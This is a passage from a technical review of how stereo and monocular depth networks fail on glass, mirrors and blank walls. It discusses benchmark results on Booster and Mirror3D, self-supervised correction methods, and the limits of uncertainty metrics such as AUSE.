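| Clear glass and mirrors | 79.5% | 53.3 | 18.9 |

Before the extra training, CREStereo's mean error on clear glass and mirrors was about 25 times its error on matt surfaces. Training on correct labels reduced it by almost two thirds, which supports the earlier argument that training data cause much of the problem. Monocular networks improved less. The relative error of DPT, the best of them, fell from 10.0% to 8.2% on clear glass and mirrors, while that of MiDaS rose from 9.4% to 9.9%. Zama Ramirez and colleagues think that monocular networks need far more labelled scenes because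 they rely on context.

### Why the two kinds of network differed

Clear glass and mirrors share a class in that table, so the researchers also marked them separately. CREStereo was wrong by more than two pixels on 83.7% of transparent pixels and 81.3% of mirror pixels, but its errors on mirrors were much larger, with a root-mean-square error of 153 pixels compared with 50 on transparent surfaces. DPT, by contrast, had larger errors on transparent surfaces, with an average relative error of 11% compared with 6% on mirrors.

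As described above, Zama Ramirez and colleagues think that a stereo network looking at glass very likely matches the background behind it. The network searches for a point at column x in the left image only to the left of x in the right image, since any real point in front of the cameras must appear there. For mirrors, they suggest that the match for the reflected content lies outside this range, and that the network then produces large artefacts.

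With a flat mirror, the match still lies to the left of x, because a reflection has the same disparity as a real object behind the mirror's surface, as with the lamp in the earlier example. A concave mirror can produce negative disparity by focusing light towards a point behind the cameras, but that wouldn't explain large errors on ordinary wall mirrors.

The distance to the reflected objects might explain why errors are larger on mirrors than on glass. For the cameras in the earlier example, a surface at Z metres has a disparity of 84/Z pixels. A glass jar 1 m away has a disparity of 84 pixels and a wall 20 cm behind it has 70, so matching the wall gives an error of 14 pixels. If a mirror 1 m away reflects a wall 3 m in front of it, the reflection appears 4 m away and has a disparity of 21 pixels. The error is then 63 pixels, more than four times as large, even though every match is correct.

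This explanation can be tested on flat mirrors, where a reflection never has a disparity below zero. Matching the reflection therefore can't produce an error larger than the mirror's own disparity. If CREStereo's errors exceed that limit, it must also be making false matches.

For DPT, Zama Ramirez and colleagues argue that a transparent object is hard to notice because the background appears as if nothing were in front of it, whereas a mirror shows something that doesn't fit its surroundings. The claim about transparent objects agrees with the optics of a clean pane, but the claim about mirrors depends on the room, since a mirror at the end of a corridor can look just like a doorway. The argument also rests on few scenes, 21 in the monocular test and 26 in the stereo test. Because the tests use different scenes, the two networks' errors can't be compared directly.

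### Painting over glass to make training labels

Painting real objects is slow, so in *Learning Depth Estimation for Transparent and Mirror Surfaces*, Costanzino, Zama Ramirez and colleagues (2023) coloured them in photographs instead. They used two photo collections in which people had already outlined the surfaces, Trans10K for transparent objects and MSD for mirrors. They filled each outlined area with a uniform random colour and passed the altered photograph to a monocular network. A glass door becomes a coloured panel, which the network tends to place in the door frame instead of at the back of the next room.

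One colour can fail, for example if it resembles the wall behind the object. The program therefore uses five colours and takes the median at each pixel:

label = median of network(image painted in colour i), for i = 1 to 5.

The researchers then trained the same network to produce these labels from the original, unpainted photographs. No step requires a measured distance. They tested DPT on Booster's training scenes, which it hadn't used, and obtained these results on transparent and mirror surfaces:

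| Network and input | Mean error | Pixels within 5% of the true depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original DPT, ordinary photographs | 113 mm | 37.7% |
| Original DPT, surfaces painted using human outlines | 57 mm | 46.0% |
| Original DPT, surfaces painted using predicted outlines | 111 mm | 31.8% |
| DPT retrained on its own unpainted estimates | 119 mm | 38.0% |
| DPT retrained on labels from painted photographs | 71 mm | 54.7% |

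Retraining the network on its own estimates from unpainted photographs brought no improvement, so the gain comes from the paint rather than from seeing more photographs of glass. MiDaS also improved, and its mean error fell from 122 to 94 mm. Neither network became worse on other surfaces.

The third row of the table shows why a robot can't just paint over glass in its camera images as it drives. It would need another network to find the glass, and the two that Costanzino and colleagues tried worked poorly on Booster's scenes. Some of the predicted outlines spread far beyond the object, and painting over the outlined areas raised DPT's mean error across the whole image from 75 to 98 mm. The same networks were still useful for making labels, because the photographs used for that were similar to their training images. In a smaller experiment, using their outlines instead of human ones raised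 the retrained network's error only from 68 to 71 mm.

Stereo networks required a different method, because filling the glass with one colour in both images creates a textureless patch that is hard to match. In one example, the resulting label placed a mirror completely out of line with its wall. Costanzino and colleagues kept the stereo network's own disparities for ordinary surfaces and used DPT's estimates from the painted images for glass and mirrors, after fitting the scale and shift of those estimates to the surroundings. Retraining on these merged labels reduced mean error on glass and mirrors from 12.4 to 5.0 pixels for CREStereo and from 13.5 to 5.8 for RAFT-Stereo, measured at a quarter of the full resolution.

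The labels are still a network's estimates. They don't give the depth of the background behind a pane, but the procedure doesn't check whether the depth they give for the coloured panel is correct.

### Results from the NTIRE 2025 challenge

*NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images* (Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent figures from a competition on Booster. The organisers kept the true depths of the test images secret. About 177 people registered, and four teams completed each of the two tracks.

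In the monocular track, the best entry, by the team Lavreniuk, estimated depth to within 5% of the true value on 87.7% of glass and mirror pixels, compared with 45.2% for the baseline, an older network called ZoeDepth. Lavreniuk's average relative error was lower on these surfaces (2.5%) than on everything else (4.1%). In the stereo track, the team SRC-B reduced the mean error on glass and mirrors to 4.7 pixels, compared with 24.7 for CREStereo. Its error still exceeded two pixels on 42.5% of these surfaces, almost twice the share on other surfaces.

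The monocular result is impressive, but it doesn't mean that monocular networks can be trusted on glass. The organisers found that, in their example images, the entries handled an oven door properly but still struggled with mirrors and water. The score combines all these surfaces, so good results on one kind can hide poor results on another. The test images also show the same scenes under different lighting, and the teams could train on similar rooms from the same dataset.

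The scoring itself helps the networks too. Because many of them output only relative depth, the organisers fit a scale and a shift to the true depths before measuring the error, and they include the glass in the fit. Suppose an image shows equal areas of a table at 1 m, a wall at 3 m and a pane at 2 m. A network gets the table and the wall right but outputs 4 m for the pane. The best fit is

depth = 0.43 × output + 0.86,

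which turns the three outputs into 1.29, 2.14 and 2.57 m. The error on the pane has shrunk from 2 m to 57 cm, while the wall, which was right, is now wrong by 86 cm. A smaller pane would affect the fit less. Costanzino and colleagues used the same kind of fit for the monocular figures above. A robot facing an unknown pane has no true depth to include in a fit.

### What an average over the whole image hides

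The overall scores in the stereo track would also have been misleading for anyone choosing a network for a building with glass doors. The team weouibaguette won over all pixels, with errors of more than two pixels on 19.3% of the image, compared with 25.5% for SRC-B. On glass and mirrors alone, weouibaguette came last among the four teams, with a mean error of 18.5 pixels, about four times SRC-B's.

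A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a glass door 2 m away covers 4% of an image. Network A is wrong by 2% everywhere else but places the door at 6 m, an error of 200%. Network B is wrong by 10% everywhere, so it places the door somewhere between 1.8 and 2.2 m. Their average relative errors are

A: 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 200% = 9.9%

B: 10%.

By this measure, A is slightly better. On the measure that decided the monocular track, the share of pixels within 5% of the true depth, A gets 96% and B gets zero. Yet a robot using A could drive into the door, while one using B would stop for it with a modest safety margin. Only a separate score for the glass shows this difference, and that requires someone to outline the glass and find its true distance.

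### Twelve networks on 123 real mirrors

Karim and colleagues measured depth error on mirrors separately for twelve sets of released weights from seven families of monocular depth networks. They used 123 indoor photographs from Mirror3D, a dataset in which people outlined each mirror and placed a plane along its surface. The photographs come from NYUv2, whose Kinect depths are too unreliable on mirrors to serve as the reference.

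Their alignment avoids the problem in the three-surface example. Most of these networks return a relative inverse depth p, so the researchers fit

1 / depth = s × p + t

using only pixels outside the mirror, and then apply the same s and t inside it. An error on the mirror can't influence the fit. They record whether the predicted surface lies behind the mirror plane, and they call a network fooled on an image if its median relative error is larger inside the mirror than outside.

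On average, the networks placed the surface behind the glass in 36.9% of the photographs and were fooled in 69.1%. The last column of the table comes from a second test by the same researchers on ScanNet++, a set of indoor videos with laser-scanned geometry. The test covers 1,433 views of mirrors in 30 scenes, and the column gives the share in which the predicted surface was more than 10% away from the true plane (20 cm for a mirror 2 m away).

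| Checkpoint | Behind the glass | Fooled | Error inside ÷ error outside | More than 10% off (ScanNet++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDepth-v2 | 19.5% | 62.6% | 1.93 | 21.8% |
| MoGe-2 | 22.8% | 74.8% | 2.19 | 21.8% |
| MoGe-3 | 23.6% | 73.2% | 2.09 | 19.4% |
| Depth Anything V2 Large | 27.6% | 65.0% | 1.82 | 23.6% |
| DepthPro | 28.5% | 65.0% | 1.91 | 31.3% |
| Depth Anything V2 Base | 30.1% | 71.5% | 2.00 | 24.9% |
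| Depth Anything V2 Small | 32.5% | 65.0% | 1.72 | 32.0% |
| Metric3D Large | 32.5% | 41.5% | 0.82 | 74.8% |
| Depth Anything 3 Large | 42.3% | 75.6% | 2.57 | 33.4% |
| Depth Anything 3 Base | 56.9% | 76.4% | 3.38 | 40.0% |
| Depth Anything 3 Small | 59.3% | 79.7% | 2.85 | 51.6% |
| Metric3D Small | 66.7% | 78.9% | 5.47 | 49.2% |

Newer networks aren't always better. All three sizes of Depth Anything 3 placed more mirrors behind the glass than any size of Depth Anything V2. Within each family that comes in several sizes, the larger checkpoints did better on this measure, but size doesn't explain the differences between families. UniDepth-v2, with 354 million parameters, did better than DepthPro, which is the largest of the twelve at 952 million.

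The "behind the glass" measure has no minimum distance, so a surface estimated 1 cm too far away counts the same as one 3 m too far away. A nearly perfect network with small random errors would place the surface behind the plane about half the time. The average of 36.9% therefore doesn't prove that the networks measured the reflected room in that share of cases. The evidence is stronger for Metric3D Small, because its estimates were behind the glass more than half the time and its error inside the mirror was more than five times its error outside.

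The "fooled" label compares a network with itself, so it can miss a network that is inaccurate everywhere. This may have happened with Metric3D Large, which was fooled least often in the Mirror3D photographs but was more than 10% off for three quarters of the mirror views on ScanNet++, the worst result of all.

The ScanNet++ measure counts only sizeable errors, which makes it more relevant to a robot, but it doesn't record their direction. It averages 35.3%, so large mistakes on mirrors remain common among recent networks. DPT's results on Booster's mirrors looked much better, with 99.7% of pixels within 25% of the true depth, but they came from a small set of scenes, after its predictions were fitted to the true depths.

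Many of these mistakes were probably avoidable. HetNet, a network trained only to find mirrors, marked 96.7% of the mirrors in the same 123 photographs, so most of the photographs must contain some sign of the mirror. With weights from a different training set, it marked only 40.7%. These figures don't include false alarms, so they don't show how often HetNet would mark a real doorway as a mirror.

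### How often the surface is the proven cause

A large error on a mirror doesn't prove that the reflection caused it. In the Mirror3D photographs, the average rate of large errors is 32 percentage points higher than the average rate of placing the surface too far away, so in at least 32% of cases the network made a large error without placing the surface behind the glass. UniDepth-v2 made a large error in 62.6% of the photographs but placed the surface too far away in 19.5%. Most of its large errors therefore can't come from treating the reflected room as real, since that would put the surface behind the mirror plane. These errors are less dangerous for a moving robot, because an obstacle that seems too near makes it stop early.

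Comparing materials doesn't isolate the cause either. On Booster, MiDaS had a relative error of 8.2% on matt surfaces and 6.3% on coloured or textured glass and uneven shiny surfaces. Coloured glass seems unlikely to be easier to measure than wood. The objects also differ in size, distance and position in the room, and any of these could affect the error.

The painting experiment of Costanzino and colleagues comes closer to proof because it changes only the surface's appearance in the photograph. Covering the glass and mirrors with flat colour reduced DPT's mean error on them from 113 to 57 mm. About half of the error therefore depended on what the surfaces transmitted or reflected. The other half remained, so it must have had another source, possibly including the flat colour itself. These figures are averages over one dataset, and the split could be quite different for a large pane.

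Sometimes an apparent network error is really an error in the benchmark's reference depth. Karim and colleagues found such a case in a set of photographs of screens. In one category, the published reference placed the screen about 2.9 pixels of disparity nearer than the stereo images did, so a network that agreed perfectly with the images would typically have counted as fooled. The team rebuilt the reference from the stereo images before scoring the networks. The usual checks on a network's output can't reveal this kind of error because they depend on the reference being correct.

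### When both surfaces are correct

All these scores treat only the distance to the first physical surface as correct. In their account of the challenge, Zama Ramirez and colleagues concede that a network that predicts the depth of the scene behind a pane may not have failed, because the definition of depth is ambiguous there. A robot might use the distance to the pane for steering and the distance to the furniture behind it to locate itself.

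A network that predicts multi-layer depth can report several distances along the same ray, such as 2 m for a glass door and 6 m for the wall behind it, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Mapping software could then mark the pane as an obstacle without losing the wall. LayeredDepth, a dataset from 2025, supports this approach by labelling which of two points is nearer and which layer each point belongs to. Because the labels give only the order of depths, a test doesn't need to fit a scale or a shift.

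Karim and colleagues tested two ordinary networks, which predict only one layer of depth, on the benchmark. Depth Anything V2 Small correctly ordered 84.8% of the point pairs where only one layer was involved and 73.7% where there were several. DepthPro's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 66.9%.

Training cannot remove all of this drop, because a single-layer network outputs only one depth per pixel. Suppose a cabinet stands 4 m away, beside the glass door. The pane is nearer than the cabinet and the wall behind the pane is further away, but the same pixel shows both the pane and the wall. If the network outputs 2 m for that pixel, it wrongly places the wall in front of the cabinet. If it outputs 6 m, it wrongly places the pane behind the cabinet.

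A second output lets the network give both answers, but the network still has to detect the pane. If it doesn't, it may output a single layer at 6 m, and the second output won't have helped the robot.

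## Measured errors on uniform surfaces and in self-supervised networks

Most of the networks in the previous tests learned from labelled distances, but self-supervised networks learn from the photometric loss. On a shiny surface, this loss can be lower for a false depth than for the true one, and on a blank surface it barely changes with depth. Godard and colleagues listed reflective and colour-saturated regions among the failures of Monodepth2. In a saturated region, such as an overexposed window, every pixel has the maximum value, so the right match is as hard to find as on a white wall.

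Later methods for reflective surfaces look for the pixels where the loss is misleading, then ignore or replace its signal there.

### Detecting highlights from disagreement

A lamp reflected in a polished table appears below the tabletop. Shi and colleagues show that the photometric loss is then lowest at a depth beyond the table, so the network places the highlight too far away. But the highlight slides across the table as the camera moves, and each part of the table looks normal in many frames.

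Their method, 3D Distillation, uses those frames. The researchers train three self-supervised networks with different architectures: Monodepth2, HR-Depth and MonoViT. They merge a network's depth maps from a whole video into a 3D model of the room, then read a second depth for each pixel from that model. If the three networks' predictions for a pixel have a standard deviation of 0.4 or more (presumably in metres), the pixel's training label comes from the 3D model. Otherwise, the label is the network's own prediction. They then train a new network on these labels.

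Merging roughly averages the depth maps. If one frame in ten places a spot on the table 80 cm too far away and the others are right, the merged surface is only about 8 cm too far away. The average is also blurry, so the researchers don't use it everywhere. With Monodepth2, labels taken entirely from the 3D model gave an average relative error of 18.9% on images with reflective surfaces, hardly better than the 19.2% from the network's own predictions. Combining the two reduced the error to 15.6%.

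The researchers also tried other ways of choosing the pixels, but disagreement between networks worked best, at least for highlights. Replacing a prediction whenever it was more than 25% deeper than the 3D model gave an error of 17.2%, and checking whether three neighbouring frames agreed gave 16.3%.

### Detecting highlights by removing them

In their paper on intrinsic images, Choi and colleagues detect reflections with a single network. It divides each image into two parts,

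image = diffuse part × residual part,

where the diffuse part should look the same from every position and the residual part may change with the viewpoint. Suppose a spot on the floor has a value of 120 in one view, but a highlight raises it to 240 in the other. The two images differ by 120 grey levels at the correct depth. If the network assigns the highlight a residual of 2, dividing by it leaves 120 in both views, and the difference disappears.

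The method calculates the photometric error with and without the residual part, and expresses each relative to the typical errors in its own image. It treats a pixel as reflective if removing the residual reduces this relative error, and ignores such pixels when training depth. An extra loss requires different scenes to have different diffuse images, which prevents the network from making every diffuse image plain white and putting the whole picture into the residual. On a test set of reflective scenes, Monodepth2's error was 18.1%. The method reduced it to 17.6% without the extra loss and to 16.3% with it.

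The triplet-mining method of Choi and colleagues also uses the camera geometry between viewpoints to compare two photometric errors. It applies its penalty to the pixels that this comparison identifies as reflective.

### What the methods gained

Shi and colleagues selected their test images from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scenes recorded with an RGB-D scanner. Their validation set has 439 images with reflective surfaces and 1,012 without. Choi and colleagues tested the intrinsic-image method on the same images. The table gives the average relative error of each network before and after the change in training.

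| Network | Reflective: original | Reflective: 3D Distillation | Reflective: intrinsic images | Other: original | Other: 3D Distillation | Other: intrinsic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 20.6% | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.9% | 15.9% | 17.4% |
| HR-Depth | 21.3% | 15.3% | 16.0% | 16.9% | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| MonoViT | 17.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 14.4% |

Retraining alone explains little of the improvement. When MonoViT learned from the original predictions without the 3D model, its error on the reflective images fell only from 17.9% to 17.6%.

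The gain is larger when the errors are squared, which gives more weight to the worst ones. MonoViT's squared error was 0.206 on the reflective images and 0.074 on the others. 3D Distillation reduced these to 0.068 and 0.065, almost eliminating the difference between the two sets. MonoViT was the most accurate of the three networks, but reflections increased its squared error by the largest factor. Shi and colleagues suggest that stronger networks are more influenced by reflections because they capture more fine detail.

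These scores cover whole images, so they don't give the error on the shiny table or floor alone. If Monodepth2's error outside the reflective surfaces was 16.9%, as in the other images, an overall error of 20.6% would imply an error of 54% on reflective surfaces that covered 10% of each image, or 29% on ones that covered 30%. The reference depths are also uncertain because RGB-D cameras can fail on shiny surfaces too.

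Choi and colleagues also ran their intrinsic-image networks on Booster, which contains more glass and mirrors. Monodepth2's error fell from 52.0% to 47.1% and MonoViT's from 41.8% to 39.6%. These networks were trained on ScanNet and their outputs weren't fitted to the true depths, so the figures can't be compared with DPT's much lower errors on Booster. Choi and colleagues' figures also cover all surfaces, so the improvement may have come from glossy objects instead of panes and mirrors.

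### Mirrors that look consistent

Both kinds of detection rely on inconsistency. In the earlier mirror example, a lamp's reflection appears 3.5 m away, although the mirror is at 1.5 m. If all three networks learn to output 3.5 m, their standard deviation is close to zero and 3D Distillation keeps their predictions. Replacing them with an average over many frames wouldn't help, because every frame shows 3.5 m. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle mirrors.

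The intrinsic-image method has the same problem. The photometric error is already near zero at the depth of the reflection, so removing a residual can't reduce it. A clean pane with a room behind it should go undetected for the same reason. The triplet-mining method can't handle mirrors or transparent objects either.

*EfficientDepth* (2025), which presents a monocular network for generating new views of a scene, favors estimating the depth of reflected objects because this moves them correctly when the viewpoint changes. In its example image, EfficientDepth and the first version of Depth Anything estimate the depth of the reflected objects, while Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro estimate the depth of the reflective surface. The photometric loss also rewards a network for reconstructing another view, so on a mirror it suits view generation better than it suits a robot, which needs the depth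 of the surface.

### Patch and plane constraints for blank walls

Too many different depths for a blank wall can satisfy a self-supervised network's training objective. Indoor methods such as P²Net (2020) narrow the options with assumptions about small patches and large flat surfaces.

A patch constraint compares a small window of pixels rather than one pixel, and assumes the whole window lies at one depth or on one plane. In the earlier white wall example, a pixel at column 400 could match at any disparity from 0 to 300. A window from column 390 to 410 could match at any disparity from 0 to 290, so the range of possible depths barely changes. The window helps near the edge of the wall. If it includes part of a door frame, only a disparity that lines up the frame in both images gives a good match, and the blank pixels beside the frame receive the same depth or plane.

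A plane constraint can carry this information further. A flat surface satisfies

n₁X + n₂Y + n₃Z = 1

for some fixed numbers n₁, n₂ and n₃. Dividing by Z, and using x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z for the position in the image, gives

1/Z = (n₁/f)x + (n₂/f)y + n₃.

Disparity is proportional to 1/Z, so on a flat wall it changes at a constant rate across the image:

disparity = ax + by + c.

To use this in training, a program divides the image into regions that probably belong to one flat surface. It then finds the a, b and c that best fit the network's current disparities in each region, and adds to the loss the average distance between those disparities and the fit. According to Shi and colleagues, some indoor methods find these regions with superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, while others use vanishing points, where parallel lines in the scene appear to meet.

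With this constraint, training favours a steady slope over a sudden step for the receding wall described earlier, where the smoothness loss barely distinguished the two. The slope fits the plane exactly and has no penalty. A step from 30 to 20 pixels is penalised because its disparities differ from the best straight line by about 2 pixels on average.

Reliable matches are still needed to fix the plane's position, because any flat surface satisfies the constraint. If good matches at a door frame and a corner give disparities of 30 and 20, the wall midway between them must have a disparity of 25, or a depth of about 3.4 m with the earlier cameras. Matches on a small picture in the middle of the wall fix the plane less accurately. If the picture's left and right edges are at columns 250 and 350, and their matches are wrong by half a pixel in opposite directions, the fitted plane is wrong by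 3 pixels at column 600. If the true disparity there is 20, the wall can appear at 4.9 m instead of 4.2 m.

The choice of regions can also introduce errors. A white wall and a white ceiling may form one superpixel, and the constraint then pulls both towards a single plane that fits neither. The constraint does not prevent errors on a glass pane in front of a flat wall, because the wall is as flat as the pane.

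### Learned knowledge of rooms and roads

Recent methods can replace these fixed assumptions with a monocular network's output. *Integrating Disparity Confidence Estimation into Relative Depth Prior-Guided Unsupervised Stereo Matching* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses Depth Anything V2 to guide a stereo network that trains without true disparities, because the usual losses perform poorly on textureless regions and repetitive patterns.

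Their program compares each pixel with its neighbours in both maps. A neighbour votes for the pixel's disparity if the maps agree on which of the two pixels is nearer, and if the disparity changes gently where the relative depth is stable and sharply where the relative depth jumps. The pixel's confidence is the share of favourable votes. Suppose the stereo network puts a false step in the middle of a wall that Depth Anything V2 shows as smooth. A pixel beside the step has eight neighbours, and the three across the step vote against its disparity, so its confidence is 5/8. Training then uses only the confident disparities to learn the order of depths from the monocular map.

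Liu and colleagues report the best accuracy among unsupervised methods on the KITTI stereo benchmarks, but that result covers complete road scenes and doesn't give an error for bare indoor walls. The method depends on Depth Anything V2 being right. If both networks show the wall behind a pane of glass as smooth and flat, the votes are favourable and the method assigns high confidence to the wrong depth.

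In a broader competition, Qian and colleagues found that the gap between supervised and self-supervised monocular networks was largest in indoor scenes. But the self-supervised networks had trained only on driving data, so their unfamiliarity with rooms could explain the gap even if blank walls posed no special difficulty.

### Stereo networks that disagree with themselves

Current stereo networks still have trouble with textureless regions. *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (Knott, Luvizon and colleagues, 2026) examines FoundationStereo, a network trained on large amounts of synthetic data that also uses a monocular network. Like most stereo networks, it estimates disparity only for the left image. To get disparity for the right image, Knott and colleagues swap the two images, flip them horizontally and run the network again. The two results often differ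 in textureless regions and on transparent or reflective surfaces, where the two runs can produce different plausible depths.

The comparison needs no true distances. If the left result gives pixel x a disparity d, the right result should give pixel x − d the same disparity. On a blank wall, the runs might return 30 and 24 pixels, so at least one is wrong. On the clean pane in the earlier example, both could return 21 pixels, the disparity of the wall behind it, and the check would find no error even though the pane's disparity is 56. The check may catch some errors on real glass, since Knott and colleagues' examples from Booster show disagreement there, perhaps because of reflections and visible edges.

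It also marks many pixels that are hidden from one camera. On Middlebury, a set of stereo images with accurate reference depths, FoundationStereo's two results differed by more than one pixel at 9.9% of pixels. Excluding the hidden pixels reduced this to 2.0%.

Knott and colleagues add a small component that gives each run a measure of its disagreement with the other while the run refines its estimate. This more than halved the disagreement on Booster. In 14 of 15 combinations of benchmark and network, accuracy was at least as good as that of a comparable network without the component. But they point out that two depth maps can agree because both are wrong in the same way. They measure accuracy separately at object edges and in hidden regions, but not on textureless surfaces, so their figures can't show how much accuracy improved on bare walls.

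### Adding texture with a projector

Projecting a pattern onto a blank wall adds the texture that stereo matching needs. If every patch of the pattern is unique along its row, only one disparity matches. A pattern that repeats every 40 columns would leave some ambiguity. For example, with the cameras described earlier, a wall at 4 m has a disparity of 21 pixels, but a match at 61 pixels would look equally good and place the wall at 1.4 m.

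The accuracy of Booster's labels on flat regions is some evidence that projected texture works. With the earlier cameras, the same average disparity error would give a depth error of about 2.5 mm for a wall 2 m away. However, those labels combine many projected patterns with manual cleaning, so a robot's camera with one projector shouldn't be expected to do as well. The pattern also fades with distance, while daylight doesn't weaken in the same way. Each pixel receives only a sixteenth as much projector light from a matt wall at 4 m as from one at 1 m.

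On a clear pane, the projector can make a wrong match more convincing. If the wall behind the pane is blank and no pattern is projected, the stereo network has little to match there and may use the door frame to estimate the pane's depth. When the projector adds a pattern, most of the light passes through the glass and gives the wall a clear texture, so the network can precisely match the wall instead of the pane.

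### How bare walls compare with glass

CREStereo's mean error on Booster is 25 times larger on clear glass and mirrors than on matt surfaces, which include textured objects as well as any bare walls. If bare areas make up more than about 4% of the matt pixels, CREStereo's mean error on them is lower than on glass and mirrors, even if they account for all the error on matt surfaces.

There are also reasons to expect smaller errors on walls than on glass. A wall usually has visible boundaries with the floor, ceiling and furniture, which can help a network estimate its depth. A pane may have a visible frame, but the room behind it provides strong evidence for a different depth. Errors on a blank wall can also go in either direction, whereas a network that matches the room behind a pane always places the pane too far away.

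This advantage shrinks as the robot approaches the wall. A camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view covers a 3.5 m wide section of a wall from 3 m away, but only 1.2 m of it from 1 m away. The door frame and corners that helped determine the wall's depth may then be outside the image. The robot's map can still contain the wall from earlier measurements, but a new reading that places the wall too far away can start to erase it from the map.

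## General tests of depth uncertainty

Wrong depths on glass and blank walls would be less dangerous if the network assigned high uncertainty to the same pixels. To test whether it does, researchers need the true distances as well as the estimated depths and uncertainties. Most tests use ordinary streets and rooms, and many score only the ranking of the uncertainties, not their calibration.

### Deleting the most uncertain pixels

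A common test, sparsification, removes pixels from the depth map in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and recalculates the mean error of the remaining pixels after each step. If the ranking is good, the pixels with the largest errors go first and the mean error falls quickly. Repeating the procedure with the pixels ranked by their true errors gives the oracle curve, which shows the fastest fall that any ranking could produce.

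The area between the two curves is called the AUSE (area under the sparsification error). *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for estimates of how pixels move between video frames. An AUSE of zero means the ranking is perfect. A related measure, the AURG (area under the random gain), gives the improvement over an uncertainty that is the same everywhere, so higher is better.

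Suppose a robot in a large hall has a camera with ten pixels. Eight of them show walls about 40 m away, with depth errors of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 m. One shows the floor, with no error. The last shows a glass pane 2 m away, but the network outputs 3 m, the distance to a table behind the pane. The network's uncertainty ranks the other nine pixels perfectly by error but is lowest on the pane.

| Pixels deleted | Mean error left, deleting by uncertainty | Mean error left, deleting by true error |
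|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 2 | 3.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 4 | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 6 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 8 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 9 | 1 m (pane left) | 0 m (floor left) |

The curves differ only at the last step, by 1 m. The AUSE, which is the average difference over the ten steps from 0 to 9 deletions, is therefore 0.1 m, compared with 2.25 m for a constant uncertainty. The network achieves 96% of the possible improvement, even though it assigns its lowest uncertainty to the pixel on the surface the robot could drive into. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, is 0.99.

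The pane has so little effect because its error is smaller in metres than the harmless errors on the distant walls. With relative errors, the pane's error is 50%, while those on the walls are at most 22.5%. The AUSE is 12 percentage points, worse than the 8 points for a constant uncertainty. However, published scores average over many images. If only one image in 100 contains such a pane and the ranking is perfect in the rest, the average AUSE is 0.12 points.

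### Why a good ranking can have the wrong size

A network can rank its errors perfectly and still report uncertainties ten times too small. AUSE can't detect this because shrinking every uncertainty to a tenth of its size doesn't change their order, so the program deletes the same pixel at every step and produces the same curve.

*CUAHN-VIO* (2022), which presents a method for tracking a moving camera, also warns that two sets of uncertainty estimates can have identical sparsification plots even though one is too small and the other too large. Ranking scores are still in use. *U²Flow* (2026), for example, evaluates uncertainty in optical flow with AUSE and Spearman's correlation, neither of which changes if every uncertainty shrinks by the same factor.

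### Self-supervised networks on driving images

Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020) compared 11 ways of estimating uncertainty in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*. They trained versions of Monodepth2 on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, using single-camera video for some networks and stereo pairs for others. They then compared the predicted depths with laser measurements up to 80 m away, deleting 2% of the pixels at a time.

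The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved, calculated as AURG / (AUSE + AURG) from the published scores for relative error. A perfect ranking would score 100%, and a constant uncertainty would score 0%.

| Source of the uncertainty | Trained on video | Trained on stereo pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the depths for an image and its mirror image | 21% | 36% |
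| Dropout, eight runs | 0% | −39% |
| Ensemble of eight networks, each trained on a quarter of the data | 2% | 51% |
| Eight snapshots from one training run | −2% | 51% |
| Extra output that predicts the photometric loss | 14% | 30% |
| Likelihood loss based on the photometric error | 34% | 62% |
| Second network trained on the first one's depths (self-teaching) | 46% | 61% |
| Ensemble with the likelihood loss | 36% | 66% |
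| Ensemble with self-teaching | 49% | 60% |

Researchers often judge other methods against ensembles, but here an ensemble trained on video was almost useless by itself. Poggi and colleagues attribute this to the unknown scale. Video from one camera doesn't determine distances in metres, so each network can learn a different scale. If one network's depths are 10% larger than another's, they differ by 4 m at a distance of 40 m and by 20 cm at 2 m. The disagreement then depends mostly on distance, even if both networks are accurate after rescaling. An ensemble trained on stereo pairs, which fix the scale, performs much better.

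Self-teaching worked best for networks trained on video. On glass, however, a self-taught network, like any student network, can learn its teacher's errors and assign low uncertainty to them.

An uncertainty estimate can score well on KITTI without rising on glass. *Adaptive confidence thresholding for monocular depth estimation* (2020) reports that its uncertain areas on KITTI usually lie around object boundaries and in the sky. Uncertainty that rises at boundaries can rank many ordinary errors correctly but may stay low in the middle of a glass pane.

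### Five methods on Depth Anything V2

Depth networks have improved greatly since Monodepth2, so Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) tested five uncertainty methods on Depth Anything V2 in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned three sizes of the network on four datasets to output depth in metres.

Two of the five methods add an output to the network. Learned confidence uses a confidence-weighted loss, and Gaussian likelihood uses the predicted-variance loss described earlier. The other three measure disagreement between depth predictions. Dropout compares ten runs, a sub-ensemble compares the outputs of ten final stages that share one image encoder, and test-time augmentation compares the depths for the original image with those for two flipped copies.

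The researchers count a depth as accurate if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the reference. They call a pixel uncertain if its uncertainty is above the median for its image, so half the pixels always count as uncertain. Random uncertainty values would therefore flag about 50% of the wrong pixels. The table gives the share of wrong pixels each method flagged with the largest network, and the method's running time on NYUv2.

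| Method | Rooms (NYUv2) | Streets (Cityscapes) | Household objects (HOPE) | Aerial images (UseGeo) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned confidence | 26.8% | 48.8% | 42.6% | 47.7% | 57 ms |
| Gaussian likelihood | 91.2% | 62.0% | 60.8% | 29.4% | 57 ms |
| Dropout | 79.8% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 66.9% | 570 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 73.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% | 57.7% | 132 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 59.8% | 43.1% | 57.6% | 59.6% | 173 ms |

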